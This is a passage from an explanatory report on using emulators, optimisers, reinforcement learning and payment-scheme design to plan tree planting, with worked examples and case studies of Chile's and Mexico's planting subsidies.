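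Williamson explains that the models' climate data are too coarse to describe a single field. They cover areas of 1 to 12 square kilometres, and even the smallest of these could hold dozens of fields. His team therefore estimates conditions at a finer scale, using physical rules where they work well, such as the fall in temperature with altitude, and statistical methods for the rest. It fits emulators only for the area that a user cares about. Few individual fields have records of soil carbon, soil moisture or leftover nutrients, although carbon estimates are extremely sensitive to them. The team plans to infer them from satellite observations and the environment department's crop-yield data, but until it can, carbon estimates for single fields will look more certain than they are.

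NetZeroPlus describes a workshop where users tried a prototype and an app that lets them pick an area and build a tool around their organisation's priorities. They liked being able to compare several feasible plans.

Emulators can also reveal failures that a survival check in the first few years would miss. In one set of results, conifers in parts of the south-east appeared to die off under every climate scenario before storing 20 per cent of the carbon they could have held, apparently because the area becomes too hot and dry for them within 20 years. Williamson warns that his colleagues are still studying the processes behind the simulations.

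An emulator's errors can be large. *Generalised Bayes Linear Inference* describes an emulator, fitted to 366 runs of a simulator, that predicts how much land British landowners will plant. The paper reports typical errors of 2.9 million and 2.1 million hectares on two policies held back for testing. Constraints that stop a predicted curve from changing direction cut the errors to 1.7 million and 1.9 million hectares, which is still more than three times the 500,000 hectares the UK wants to plant. The test was only a demonstration, so an emulator built for a real scheme may do much better, though its developers would have to show that it does.

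A model that is accurate for one quantity may be less accurate for another. *Tabular Foundation Models as Emulators for Forecasting Terrestrial Ecosystem Dynamics* (2026) tested a general-purpose prediction model, TabPFN-3.5, as an emulator of a well-established forest model at 50,779 sites around the world. TabPFN-3.5 had the lowest error for tree height and came close to the best for soil carbon, but it was less accurate for above-ground tree mass and the flow of carbon in and out of the forest. A department with a carbon target should ask for the carbon errors, even if the error for tree height is low.

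### Estimating carbon and water effects

Wang and colleagues estimate that new forest takes up an average of 3.15 (±1.76) tonnes of carbon per hectare per year over its first 30 years, and 5.28 tonnes in the tropics. A tonne of carbon corresponds to 3.67 tonnes of CO₂, so the global average is about 11.6 tonnes of CO₂. Studies and policies use both units, and an adviser that mixes them up will set a target almost four times too large or too small.

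Most of the carbon gain is in the trees, but the soil can also gain or lose carbon. Wang and colleagues fitted a machine-learning model to 1,595 paired observations from planted sites to predict soil carbon. Soils that start with little carbon, such as those under cropland, tend to gain some, while carbon-rich soils can lose it. For northern Europe, the model predicts a loss of 0.49 tonnes a year where forest is restored on carbon-rich soils, plus or minus 0.63, so a gain is also possible. Only 13 per cent of the observations came from land that had recently been forest, so there is least evidence for the kind of planting that many governments favour.

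Trees also darken the land, which then absorbs more sunlight and warms. Wang and colleagues estimate that across the 120 million hectares that are both pledged and suitable, this warming could cancel about a tenth of the benefit of the carbon stored by 2050.

Planting targets are harder to set for water than for carbon. Trees can lower flood peaks, but they also draw water from the ground and release it into the air, which can make shortages worse. A plan's carbon total is close to the sum of its parcels, whereas a wood's effect on water depends on where it stands in the river basin and what is planted around it. The method the adviser should use to choose sites depends largely on this difference.

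### Choosing the sites

When benefits add up, integer optimisation is the natural choice. The optimiser in the Northmoor example used it to find the most carbon for a fixed budget. To find the cheapest plan that meets a carbon target T, the same symbols (x for whether a parcel is in the plan, c for its cost, b for its carbon) need one addition, p for predicted survival:

minimise Σcx, subject to Σpbx ≥ T

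Integer optimisation can prove how close a plan's cost is to the lowest possible. Take the three Northmoor parcels again, ignoring survival, and suppose the target is 1,300 tonnes. Parcel A stores 900 tonnes for £60,000, B stores 700 for £50,000 and C stores 600 for £40,000. If the optimiser could split parcels, the cheapest plan would be all of C and seven-ninths of A, for £86,667. No plan made of whole parcels can cost less than that. B and C together store exactly 1,300 tonnes for £90,000, which is at most 4 per cent more expensive than the best possible plan. For larger problems, the software divides the choices into cases and repeats the calculation until the gap between the cost of its best plan and the proven minimum is small enough to ignore, and an auditor can ask to see that gap.

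The proof depends on benefits that add up, but *Selecting cells in a raster database for maximal impact intervention* (2022) deals with a case where they don't. The Tabacay basin in Ecuador supplies drinking water to the city of Azogues, and planting trees on its farmland can keep soil out of the river. Trees on one cell of the map alter what flows into the cells below, so the value of planting each cell depends on which others are already planted. The software simulates planting each of 27,246 candidate cells in turn, adds the best one to the plan, and repeats this with the rest. Choosing 1,000 cells one at a time would take almost 27 million simulations. The method also never reverses a choice, even if a later choice makes it pointless.

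A genetic algorithm searches among whole plans instead. It starts with a set of random plans and scores each one. It then keeps the better ones, combines parts of them, makes a few random changes and scores the results, repeating this cycle over many generations. *Scenario and Sensitivity Analysis for Flooding Vulnerability using Genetic Algorithms* (2017) compares this to breeding dogs or cattle for desirable traits. It says the main drawback is that the method is good at finding a solution, but probably not the best one. The method also offers no equivalent of the 4 per cent bound.

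Siham El Garroussi and colleagues at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used a genetic algorithm in 2026 to decide which abandoned croplands in Europe to turn into forest. Their objective, in general form, is:

maximise W(plan)

Here W is the amount of water that the land retains under the whole plan, and a physical model of river flow limits what the algorithm can choose. According to ECMWF's *The machine learning method advising on tree planting for water sustainability*, well-chosen sites reduced river flooding by up to 43 per cent, while sites chosen at random mostly had no effect. But the median reduction was 3.1 per cent, so a minister who promised a river town a 43 per cent reduction would almost certainly fail to deliver it.

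The optimised plans also cut water loss through evaporation and transpiration by up to 60 per cent. Effects were best with tree cover between 40 and 80 per cent, so planting more can be worse. With 2°C of warming, the results of the optimised and random plans changed by similar amounts, so the optimised ones kept their advantage. All of these effects come from simulations, and nobody has yet tested them by planting the forests and measuring the rivers.

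Neither method is designed for choices that depend on what happened last year. For this, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, built CAPTAIN, the reinforcement-learning planner mentioned earlier. The 2022 version chooses land to protect. Its objective is:

maximise the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, without exceeding the budget

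Each r is the reward for one time step. In the main version, the total reward counts the species that have not gone extinct. At each step, a neural network takes in facts about every unit of land, such as its cost, rare species and species not yet protected elsewhere, and gives each unit a probability of being selected. The simulation then protects a unit and moves forward in time, with populations spreading or dying back as the climate and human pressure change. To train the network, the software makes small random changes to the network's settings, runs a full simulation with each version, and shifts the settings towards those that earned high rewards.

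Silvestro and colleagues compared CAPTAIN with Marxan, the most widely used conservation planning software. In 250 simulations where each program spent its whole budget at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64 per cent of cases and reduced species loss by an average of 9.2 per cent. When the programs protected one unit at a time and CAPTAIN received fresh monitoring data at each step, it did better in 77 per cent of cases and the average reduction was 18.5 per cent. The researchers also tested both programs on real data for 1,517 tree species in Madagascar, aiming to protect at least a tenth of every species' range on a limited budget. CAPTAIN met this target in 68 per cent of runs and Marxan in at most 2 per cent.

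The gains look real, but CAPTAIN had some advantages. Marxan's standard objective is to meet conservation targets at the lowest cost, so Silvestro and colleagues had to adapt it to work within a fixed budget. They had also trained CAPTAIN on the same kind of simulated world in which they tested it, although this does not apply to the Madagascar data. Marxan also uses a search that may miss the best plan, so the comparison does not show whether CAPTAIN would beat exact integer optimisation on a single-step problem.

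A later version chooses land to restore, and *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* writes out its reward as a weighted sum:

reward = (carbon weight × carbon gain) + (species weight × species gain) + (cost weight × money saved)

Horn, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) also used CAPTAIN at the regional scale. In *Identifying valuable forest habitats for conservation in north-western Germany*, they used it to pick the most valuable 30 per cent of forest sites in North Rhine-Westphalia. Accounting for the cost of forgoing other land uses made little difference to the protection of the most endangered birds.

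For most planting schemes, a department should start with integer optimisation because it is the easiest method to check. Flood protection may justify a genetic algorithm, and a programme that will adjust its plans every year may justify reinforcement learning. The invented region has two kinds of land and one target, so a spreadsheet is enough.

### Reporting the target as a range

The 7,430 hectares in the invented region come from a central estimate of survival, and survival could turn out higher or lower. Suppose that the survival model puts the valley at 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, following a normal distribution. To keep the sums short, hold the town edge at exactly 80 per cent. Each possible target then has its own chance of success:

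| Area planted | Cost per year | Valley survival needed | Chance of removing 40,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,750 ha | £3.69m | 80% | 2% |
| 7,270 ha | £4.00m | 72% | 33% |
| 7,430 ha | £4.10m | 70% | 50% |
| 7,980 ha | £4.43m | 64% | 90% |
| 8,000 ha (all available land) | £4.44m | 63% | 91% |

A target based on the central estimate has an even chance of capturing the intended amount of carbon. Raising the chance to 90 per cent takes another 550 hectares and £330,000 a year. Staying within the £4 million limit lowers the chance to one in three. The adviser can calculate these trade-offs, but the minister decides how much risk of failure is acceptable.

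The width of the range depends on whether plots fail separately or together. The 5,430 valley hectares would make about 775 plots of seven hectares. If each plot had a 70 per cent chance of survival, independent of the others, overall survival would almost always fall between 67 and 73 per cent. But a drought hits every plot in the same year, and a flaw in the survival model affects every prediction. Software that treats such errors as independent will report far too narrow a range. An official can test for this by asking what the target would have been after the worst drought on record.

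The choice of places is uncertain too. CAPTAIN's developers ran it 30 times on Brazil's Atlantic Forest, filling in missing data with different plausible values. The areas it chose overlapped by 94 per cent from run to run when carbon was the priority, and by 74 per cent when threatened species were. Adding random errors to the carbon and cost data brought the lowest overlap down to 51 per cent.

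The carbon-focused plans stored 69 to 70 tonnes of carbon per hectare, and those that gave carbon and species equal weight stored 54 to 59. The amount varied much less within each policy than between the two, so in this case the minister's priorities affected carbon storage more than the missing data did.

Repeated runs can show which parts of a map are reliable. *Integrating regional conservation priorities for multiple objectives into national policy* ran the Marxan software 100 times for each scenario and counted how often the software selected each place. A department could do the same for planting, then approve the parcels selected in nearly every run and send surveyors to those selected in about half, where better data are most likely to change the plan.

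In the invented region all of this uncertainty falls on the valley. The town edge is cheaper per tonne, so every plan that meets the carbon target at least cost uses all of it. A regional target should show the difference:

> The recommended plan is to plant all 2,000 hectares at the town edge, 5,430 hectares in the valley (with an 80 per cent range of 4,970 to 5,980) and none of the upland peat. It has an even chance of removing 40,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year and costs £4.10 million a year, which is £100,000 over the limit. Staying within the limit would reduce that chance to one in three. There is a 9 per cent chance that even planting all the available land would not meet the 40,000-tonne target. These figures assume that 80 per cent of trees at the town edge survive, and they leave out emissions from food grown elsewhere.

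## Designing payments that landowners will act on

The recommended plan for the invented region needs 7,430 hectares of other people's land, so the government has to offer a payment that the right owners will accept and then earn. An AI adviser can calculate such a payment, but only the owners know what planting would cost them and how well they look after the trees.

When the payer can't see landowners' costs, the result can be adverse selection, where a scheme attracts the wrong participants because the payer can't tell them apart. Suppose one farmer is about to retire and would plant for £450 a hectare, while a neighbour with a good dairy contract needs £800. Both have a reason to say they need £800. A single rate of £620 overpays the first and loses the second, and some of the money may go to people who meant to plant anyway. Hidden effort leads to moral hazard, where a paid participant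 does less work because the payer can't see it. An owner may plant the saplings, collect the money and never repair the deer fence. England had around 103,000 farm holdings in 2023, and Hanley (2025) points out in *Economic incentives for biodiversity conservation on farmland* that observing what each one does would be very costly.

Both problems affect real schemes. Rees, Finger and Grovermann studied a voluntary Swiss scheme that pays farmers to plough less in *Do reduced tillage incentives effectively target soil erosion hotspots?* (2026). Across 301,114 observations of arable plots, they found that enrolment clearly did not match erosion risk. The OECD's *Making Agri‑Environmental Payments More Cost Effective* reports mounting evidence that a large majority of schemes paying farmers for environmental work underperform because of weak design, including poor targeting.

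### What the government pays for

The simplest offer is a flat rate per hectare. In the invented region, planting costs an owner £150 a hectare on upland peat, £420 at the town edge and £600 in the valley. The table shows who accepts each of four offers, assuming that all the trees survive and leaving out emissions from food grown elsewhere:

| Offer | Land planted | Cost per year | Net CO₂ removed per year | Cost per tonne |
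|---|---|---|---|---|
| £420 per hectare | 10,000 ha of peat, 2,000 ha at the town edge | £5.04m | 2,000 t | £2,520 |
| £620 per hectare | All 18,000 ha | £11.16m | 50,000 t | £223 |
| £620 per hectare, peat excluded | 8,000 ha | £4.96m | 60,000 t | £83 |
| £80 per tonne | 8,000 ha | £4.80m | 60,000 t | £80 |

A flat rate cannot keep peat out, because peat owners have the lowest costs and accept first, as they did in the British flat-rate scheme. At £620 a hectare, peat owners receive £6.2 million of the £11.16 million total, and their planting emits 10,000 tonnes. A payment of £80 per tonne removed would give peat owners nothing. It would pay £640 for a valley hectare and £480 for a town-edge hectare, which covers owners' costs in both places.

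Excluding peat from the flat-rate scheme removes the same 60,000 tonnes as paying per tonne does, for only £160,000 more, and an official can enforce the exclusion with a soil map. Whether a more elaborate payment is worth the trouble depends on how much the remaining land varies.

Day, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Natural capital approaches for the optimal design of policies for nature recovery*, simulated a £1 billion scheme to turn farmland in England into woodland or flower-rich grassland. They divided England's farmland into 59,648 parcels and gave each an imaginary owner who wants to maximise profit. The owner can choose woodland or grassland, with or without public access, and takes part only if the payment covers the lost farm income and the cost of the work, plus 15 per cent for the trouble of joining. The Natural Environment Valuation models, which also produced the British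 comparison of planting plans, then estimate each project's value to the public. Unlike in that comparison, the estimates include emissions from food production displaced overseas.

The researchers compared four ways of paying:

- A cost-based payment per hectare offers the median cost of each type of project. This resembles current British practice.
- An optimised payment per activity is still a rate per hectare for each type of project, but software chooses the rates that buy the most public benefit.
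- A payment per unit of environmental change sets a price for each tonne of CO₂, each reduction in river pollution and so on, and adds up what a project earns.
- A payment per unit of value pays for what those changes are worth to people, so cutting flood flows above a town earns more than the same cut above empty fields.

| Basis of payment | Public benefit per £1 spent | Share of the theoretical maximum |
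|---|---|---|
| Hectare, at median cost | £0.86 | 26% |
| Activity, at optimised rates | £1.11 | 34% |
| Environmental change | £1.79 | 55% |
| Value | £2.63 | 81% |

The theoretical maximum is about £3.32 per £1, which the government could reach only if it knew every owner's costs and paid each owner exactly that much. The percentages come from the paper's abstract. The figures per £1 imply slightly lower percentages for the last three rows, of 33, 54 and 79 per cent.

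The cost-based rates perform badly partly because the owners who join receive an average of £1,861 per hectare more than they need. This excess is a loss to the taxpayer but income for the farmer, so the loss to society as a whole is smaller than 14p in the pound. The rates also ignore differences in what projects deliver, although average benefits per hectare vary tenfold between types of project. Within each type, owners with the cheapest projects join first, and those projects are not reliably the best ones. The correlation between cost and benefit ranges from −0.37 to 0.30 across types. A flat rate would work well if the correlation were strongly negative, because the cheap projects would then also be the valuable ones.

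Optimising the rates cuts the average overpayment to £654 per hectare. The software lowers every rate and sets the one for turning pasture into woodland at zero. The scheme then mainly pays for planting trees on arable land, where the carbon benefit is similar almost everywhere, and about 84 per cent of its benefits come from reducing greenhouse gases. The benefits of flood protection and recreation depend on location, which a rate per hectare cannot take into account. Under payment by value, recreation provides 47 per cent of the benefits, crop pollination 13 per cent and flood protection 9 per cent.

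Some of the optimised prices look like mistakes. For certain services, the software sets a price of more than £1 for £1 of benefit, because the projects that supply them also tend to supply other valuable services cheaply. An official who lowered such a price to £1 would make the scheme worse. But keeping it creates an accountability problem, because the official would have to explain to an auditor or an angry applicant a price that depends on correlations across thousands of parcels.

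Payment by environmental change also did better than payment by value when Day and colleagues added a target of making species in each of eight groups, from bees to lichens, at least 15 per cent more widespread. The best prices for environmental change met all eight targets at no extra cost. No set of prices for value could meet the targets for lichens and lower plants as well as the rest, because the measure of value leaves out most of what biodiversity is worth. Adding separate payments for species allowed the scheme to meet them all, and reduced the benefit per £1 by only about 5 per cent, to £2.49. The scheme could not meet the targets at all with cost-based rates.

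These gains are simulated, and the same models both set the prices and scored the results. If the models' estimates of how many people will visit a wood are wrong, the prices will be wrong too, but the scheme will still score well. The simulation also treats each parcel's benefits as independent, although two neighbouring woods would share visitors. It allows for owners' costs being hidden, but assumes that every owner who signs up does the work. The ranking of the four payments is more credible than the exact percentages.

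### Letting owners name their price

A government can ask landowners for bids instead of estimating their costs. In a conservation auction, each owner states the payment they would accept, and the government funds the best offers until the money runs out. Owners who ask for too much risk losing the contract, so bids give some indication of their costs, though owners who expect little competition will still add a margin.

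The scoring rule determines which bids the auction accepts. Suppose that a peat owner in the invented region bids £200 per hectare, a town-edge owner £450 and a valley owner £630. The peat bid wins if bids are ranked by price per hectare. If they are ranked by price per tonne removed, the town-edge bid comes first at £75 and the valley bid second at £78.75, while the peat bid drops out because the peat removes nothing. The OECD's *Alternative payment approaches for biodiversity conservation in agriculture* modelled several kinds of payment for wildlife habitats on farms and found that uniform payments were the least efficient and that auctions which took environmental benefits into account were the most cost-effective.

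Choosing the winning bids is the same problem as choosing parcels in the Northmoor example, with bids in place of estimated costs, so an integer optimiser can solve it and an auditor can check the answer. The problem becomes harder if the government wants woods to join up. Hanley describes auctions that score each site and add a further score for every pair of neighbouring sites that both win, so the value of a bid depends on which other bids succeed.

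A government can also encourage neighbours to enrol together by paying owners a bonus when their neighbours enrol too. In laboratory experiments this "agglomeration bonus" has produced the intended patterns of enrolled land, but coordination can weaken over time and depends on what participants know about each other's decisions. When researchers added the bonus to an auction experiment with Chinese farmers, the farmers lowered their bids but the enrolled land was no better connected.

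The main drawback of auctions is that they can discourage landowners from taking part. Hanley cites a study of a proposed water-quality auction in Iowa that could have reduced participation by up to 70 per cent compared with a contract that shared farmers' costs. Preparing a bid takes time, and the landowner may get nothing for it. A department that needs nearly all the suitable land, like the one in the invented region, gains little from competition among so few bidders.

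A targeting bonus is easier for owners to understand. Everyone who is eligible receives a basic rate, and owners inside a chosen zone receive more. In the invented region, the department could exclude peat, offer £430 per hectare everywhere else and add £180 in the valley:

town edge: 2,000 × £430 = £0.86 million

valley: 6,000 × £610 = £3.66 million

total: £4.52 million

That is £440,000 less than a flat £620 payment with peat excluded would cost for the same 60,000 tonnes, because town-edge owners no longer receive a valley price. Excluding peat still matters because its owners would take another £4.3 million if they could claim the basic rate.

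*A targeting bonus for more effective agri-environmental policy* (Zavalloni, Hanley and Simpson, 2026) tests a bonus for land inside a target zone, using a spatial model of a British case. The bonus helped most where the best land for nature also cost farmers the most to give up, which is where a flat rate does worst. The gain also depended on the size of the budget and the zone's boundary, and it eventually shrank as more of the payment went into the bonus. An adviser that recommends a bonus should therefore show results for several zones and bonus sizes, partly because owners of fields just outside the boundary will ask why it runs where it does.

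A government that makes new offers every year can also learn from the replies. If an owner refuses £450 and accepts £520 the next year, their cost is probably between the two. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) presents an algorithm based on this idea. It offers payments for different actions, observes which action the other party chooses, and narrows down the unobserved gains that would explain those choices. It usually makes the offer it currently estimates to be best, but occasionally tries another to learn more. Dogan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the algorithm's losses grow much more slowly than the number of offers.

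The paper suggests payments to forest owners as one use of its algorithm, but its simulated test concerns patients taking statins. It also acknowledges that someone who understands the algorithm can exploit it by consistently acting as if their costs were higher. Landowners talk to each other and have years to notice that a refusal is followed by a better offer. A department would need to set a public limit on how far offers can rise, or landowners will learn to wait for higher ones.

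### What makes an owner join and do the work

Bharadwaj and Narahari (2026), in *Learning Principal-Agent Contracts for Equitable Smallholder Carbon Farming under Moral Hazard*, deal with hidden costs and hidden effort together. In their model, a company pays farmers to adopt methods that store carbon in the soil, then sells the carbon. Applied to a single activity such as planting, an owner joins if:

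(y − k + a) × f − αm ≥ u₀

Here y is the profit per hectare from any change in output (negative if the owner loses crops), k is the cost of the work per hectare, a is the payment per hectare, and f is the size of the farm. Measurement, reporting and verification (MRV), which means checking whether the promised result occurred, costs m for the whole farm, and the owner pays a share α of that cost. The last term, u₀, is what the owner would earn by refusing the contract.

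If planting loses money without a payment, an owner who refuses will not plant, and u₀ is zero. Rearranging the condition then gives the lowest payment per hectare that the owner will accept:

a ≥ (k − y) + αm ÷ f

The payment per hectare must cover the net cost of planting, which is £600 in the valley, plus the owner's share of the verification cost divided by the farm's area. If verification costs each owner £600 a year, the owner of a 100-hectare valley farm needs £606 per hectare and the owner of a 10-hectare farm needs £660, even if their land is identical.

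Joining does not guarantee that the owner will look after the trees. Bharadwaj and Narahari represent effort as a number e between 0.2 and 1. It cannot fall below 0.2 because verification forces everyone to do something. Effort scales the cost of the work, the change in output and the carbon stored. If the contract also pays R for each tonne, and full effort stores c tonnes per hectare, the owner's profit per hectare before verification is:

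e × (y − k + cR) + a

The payment a is outside the bracket, so the owner gets it whatever the effort. If the bracket is positive, more effort means more profit and the owner does the job fully. If it is negative, the owner does as little as possible. Full effort therefore requires:

R ≥ (k − y) ÷ c

In the valley this is £600 ÷ 8, or £75 per tonne. If the scheme pays a flat £620 per hectare, however much carbon is removed, a valley owner who does all the work keeps £20 per hectare, while one who does a fifth of it keeps £500 and removes 1.6 tonnes instead of 8. If every owner in the region did a fifth of the work, the flat-rate scheme would remove 10,000 tonnes for its £11.16 million instead of 50,000. If the scheme instead pays £80 per tonne, a valley owner keeps £40 per hectare for doing all the work and £8 for doing a fifth of it.

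This works only if the government pays for measured tonnes. But that exposes owners to droughts and other bad luck, and Hanley notes that cautious farmers may stay out or demand more money. Some economists propose paying for the results a model predicts instead. In one British comparison with a fixed budget, paying for modelled gains in wading birds led to more birds and higher profits for farmers than paying for actions. However, owners paid for predicted tonnes receive the same money whether or not they mend the fence. Paying for predictions helps the government choose the right land but does not reward effort, so such a scheme still needs inspections.

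### A contract designed by reinforcement learning

An official can solve these conditions by hand when there is one activity and its costs are known. In Bharadwaj and Narahari's simulation, farmers choose from 12 activities. Their private costs fall as they gain experience, and the soils store less extra carbon as they fill up. The researchers therefore train a reinforcement-learning system to design the single contract that the company must offer every farmer.

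At the start of each season, the system receives population averages, such as farm size, soil carbon, the carbon stored last season and the proportion of farmers adopting each activity. It has no data on individual farmers' costs. It then sets a payment for each activity, a payment per tonne and the share of verification costs that farmers bear. Each simulated farmer picks the most profitable response for that season, and the system receives the company's profit as its reward. Early in training, the system also loses points for every farmer who doesn't adopt. The researchers reduce this penalty in stages and remove it for the last stage, so the final contract is optimised only for profit. They repeat the process for 25 simulated populations of 100 farmers, each over five seasons.

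In the model, verifying a farm costs $300 plus an amount that rises more slowly than the farm's area. This comes to about $215 per hectare for a 2-hectare farm and about $70 for a 10-hectare farm, so some small farms would stay out under any contract. To separate the effect of verification costs from that of the company's choices, Bharadwaj and Narahari calculated how many farmers would take part if they paid the same verification costs but could sell carbon directly at the full market price. They treat this as the achievable level of adoption. The contract reached 87.7 per cent of that level on large farms and 8.2 per cent on smallholdings.

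| Farm size | Farms that joined | Share of achievable adoption | Farms that joined when verification costs were shared by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 hectares | 1.7% | 8.2% | 56.5% |
| 4 to 7 hectares | 16.5% | 23.8% | 57.4% |
| 7 to 10 hectares | 77.3% | 87.7% | 56.1% |

A company that wants profit has little reason to raise its offer to attract smallholders. Raising the rate by $10 per hectare to attract a 2-hectare farm costs $20 on that farm, plus $100 on every 10-hectare farm that has already joined. The system can therefore exclude smallholders even though its reward doesn't refer to farm size and no one instructed it to exclude them.

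The last column shows what happened when the researchers charged for verification by area, at $101.30 per hectare, a rate that kept the total cost of verifying the whole population the same as before. Smallholders then joined about as often as large farms, and the number of farmers and the area enrolled both rose. Fewer large farms joined because they now bore more of the cost, and the company's profit fell by about 10 per cent. No company would choose this, so a government would have to require it or pay for verification.

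When farmers can hide how much effort they make, some join who otherwise would not. One simulated farmer would lose $6.44 per hectare by fully adopting reduced tillage, which a $3 payment does not cover. At a fifth of the effort, the loss is only $1.29, so the farmer joins. When farm sizes varied, the company captured more of the possible profit with hidden effort (62 per cent) than when farmers had to make a full effort (57 per cent), partly because it could offer lower payments. For a government, however, high enrolment is weak evidence that a scheme is working, because many participants may be doing only a fifth of the work.

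These results come from a simulation, and no real farmer received one of the contracts. The model represents soil carbon on Indian rice farms over five seasons, whereas a planting contract lasts for decades. Bharadwaj and Narahari drew farm sizes evenly between 1 and 10 hectares, although most real smallholdings are near the lower end, and they describe their figures as illustrative. They expect real exclusion to be worse, because their simulated farmers have no trouble getting credit or proving that they own their land. They did not compare reinforcement learning with simpler methods of setting the payments, so the results are not evidence that a department needs it. The finding about farm size is better supported than the percentages, because the participation condition alone shows why a fixed cost falls hardest on small farms.

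### Who drops out when verification costs money

The same thing happens in the invented region. Suppose that its 8,000 hectares outside the peat belong to 400 farms, and that the department pays £80 per tonne but charges each farm £600 a year for verification. The table shows each farm's annual gain from joining:

| Farms | Size of each | Gain with free verification | Gain after paying £600 per farm | Gain after paying £30 per hectare |
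|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in the valley | 10 ha | £400 | −£200 | £100 |
| 40 in the valley | 100 ha | £4,000 | £3,400 | £1,000 |
| 100 at the town edge | 5 ha | £300 | −£300 | £150 |
| 60 at the town edge | 25 ha | £1,500 | £900 | £750 |

With the fixed charge, 300 of the 400 farms stay out. The scheme still removes 41,000 tonnes a year for £3.28 million, so it meets the 40,000-tonne target and keeps within the £4 million limit. A minister who saw only those two figures would not know that the scheme had shut out three-quarters of the farms.

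If the charge were £30 per hectare, every farm would join and the charge would raise the same £240,000. Removal would return to 60,000 tonnes and payments to £4.8 million. That would exceed the budget limit, so the department would have to cap the scheme at 50,000 tonnes and decide whom to turn away. It would also have to verify 400 farms instead of 100. For these reasons, a government might reasonably decide to work with a hundred large farms, but it should make that choice openly. The written commission could require the adviser to report enrolment by farm size, alongside tonnes and pounds.

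### Two subsidies that backfired

Chile subsidised tree planting from 1974 to 2012 under Decree Law 701. The state paid 75 per cent of the cost of planting and protected the planted land from expropriation. The law restricted use of the money on land that was originally forest, but enforcement was lax, and some owners got round the restrictions by converting native forest to another use first.

Researchers later estimated the subsidy's effect between 1986 and 2011. They used satellite maps to work out how landowners had responded to the profits from different land uses, then simulated the period with and without the payments. Plantations expanded by about 1.27 million hectares, but the subsidy caused only about 42,000 hectares of that, or 3.3 per cent. Forestry was profitable enough that owners would have planted nearly all the rest anyway. The government had paid $408 million, an average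 of $447 per hectare, but each hectare planted because of the subsidy cost 20 to 30 times that.

The subsidy also led to the loss of about 12,000 hectares of native forest, which in southern Chile holds several times as much carbon as a plantation. The estimated effect on carbon stored above ground was a small loss that the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and biodiversity declined slightly. In a third simulation, the state perfectly enforced a ban on subsidies for land under native forest. The subsidy then added 29,000 hectares of plantation and stored about 573,000 tonnes more carbon than no subsidy. Even then, most of the money would have gone to people who were going to plant anyway.

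Mexico's Sembrando Vida ("Sowing Life") began in 2019 to restore forest and reduce rural poverty. According to Mexico News Daily's *Is the massive government tree-planting program doing more harm than good?*, it pays farmers 5,000 pesos a month to grow timber and certain crops on small plots, and only unforested plots qualify. For many farmers this is far more than they earn selling produce, so farmers with forested land had a strong reason to clear it. Bloomberg's *How Mexico’s Vast Tree-Planting Program Ended Up Encouraging Deforestation* describes saplings growing among charred stumps on the Yucatán peninsula. The previous government had paid the owner of that land to look after the jungle, but the new one slashed the budget for those payments as it introduced Sembrando Vida.

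The government denies that the programme rewards clearing. Hugo Paulín, an undersecretary at the ministry responsible, told EcoAmericas that the programme does not accept deforested or burnt land (*Impacts of Mexican agroforestry drive scrutinized*). But an analysis by the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, linked the programme to more than 72,000 hectares of forest loss in 2019. Forest near a programme can disappear for other reasons, so this figure does not prove that the programme rewards clearing.

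Perez Ponciano and Rojas (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Sembrando Vida*. They combined satellite images with administrative records for the state of Chiapas and used quasi-experimental methods, which try to isolate a policy's effect without a randomised trial. They estimate that the programme reduced forest cover by an average of 1,166 to 1,524 hectares per municipality. The result held across several measures of how far the programme had reached into each municipality. The study covers one state and does not measure the effect on poverty, although reducing poverty was half the programme's purpose.

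### Would these methods have caught the faults?

The methods in this section would have caught part of the Chilean fault. A payment per net tonne offers nothing for replacing dense native forest with a plantation that holds less carbon, just as it offers nothing for planting on peat. An adviser could also have run the simulation with and without the ban on subsidising forest land, and warned that the ban mattered a great deal. Enforcement of the ban depends on budgets and politics, and an optimiser's results will be based on full enforcement unless somebody specifies otherwise.

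They would probably have missed the larger waste, which was paying owners who would have planted anyway. Day and colleagues compare each new wood with continued farming, so their simulation has no such owners. Bharadwaj and Narahari include farmers who would adopt some activities without a payment, but their company earns carbon revenue from those activities too, so nothing in the system discourages paying for them. If it had been trained on data from Chile, it might have repeated the mistake. To catch it, the adviser would have to estimate what each owner would do without the scheme (the counterfactual) and count only the change the scheme causes. The Chilean evaluation did this with data on land use and profits. A ministry could have fitted a similar model to earlier years before it renewed the subsidy.

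The flaw in Mexico's scheme is harder to catch because the payment led landowners to change their land before they enrolled. An optimiser that excludes existing forest uses a fixed map, so it would miss such changes. Even a payment per tonne could make things worse if counting began only at enrolment. An owner could fell a mature wood, releasing its carbon, then enrol the bare ground and collect £640 per hectare each year for the 8 tonnes the new trees took up.

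A simulation would have shown this only if its landowners could clear forest. The English simulation lets owners choose among new habitats on farmland, and the Indian one lets them choose among 12 farming methods, so neither could have produced the Chiapas result. The department can add the missing option without advanced AI. For each type of owner, it can compare the income from keeping the forest with the income from clearing it and joining the scheme, allowing for the chance of getting caught. If clearing pays better, the department needs to change the offer before publishing it.

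The usual fix is to decide eligibility from satellite images taken before the government announced the scheme, so that nobody can qualify by felling trees afterwards. But the owner of a standing forest still gets nothing, while a neighbour with bare land receives 5,000 pesos a month. Paying owners to keep existing forest, as Mexico's earlier programme did, would address that, though some of the money would again go to people who had no plans to fell their trees.

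## Using language models to draft the advice

A language model can run the planning, survival and payment models described so far and turn the results into a briefing. Suppose the minister in the invented region asks how to remove 40,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year and what to pay landowners for it.

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software to look anything up. Developers give it a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it accepts. To find survival records, the model writes a search request. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, which is the text it is working from. The model then writes its next request, perhaps for a run of the optimiser. If the resulting plan is over budget, the model can change an input and request another run. When it has no more requests to make, it writes the briefing.

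The only way to tell whether a figure in the briefing came from a document, a tool or the model's training is to read the log of requests and results, if the department keeps one.

### Finding the documents

Developers call the first step retrieval. Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025), in *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, tested how much it matters. They used Conservation Evidence, a University of Cambridge database that summarises studies of what conservation actions achieve. Ten language models available in 2024 answered 1,867 four-option multiple-choice questions about the database.

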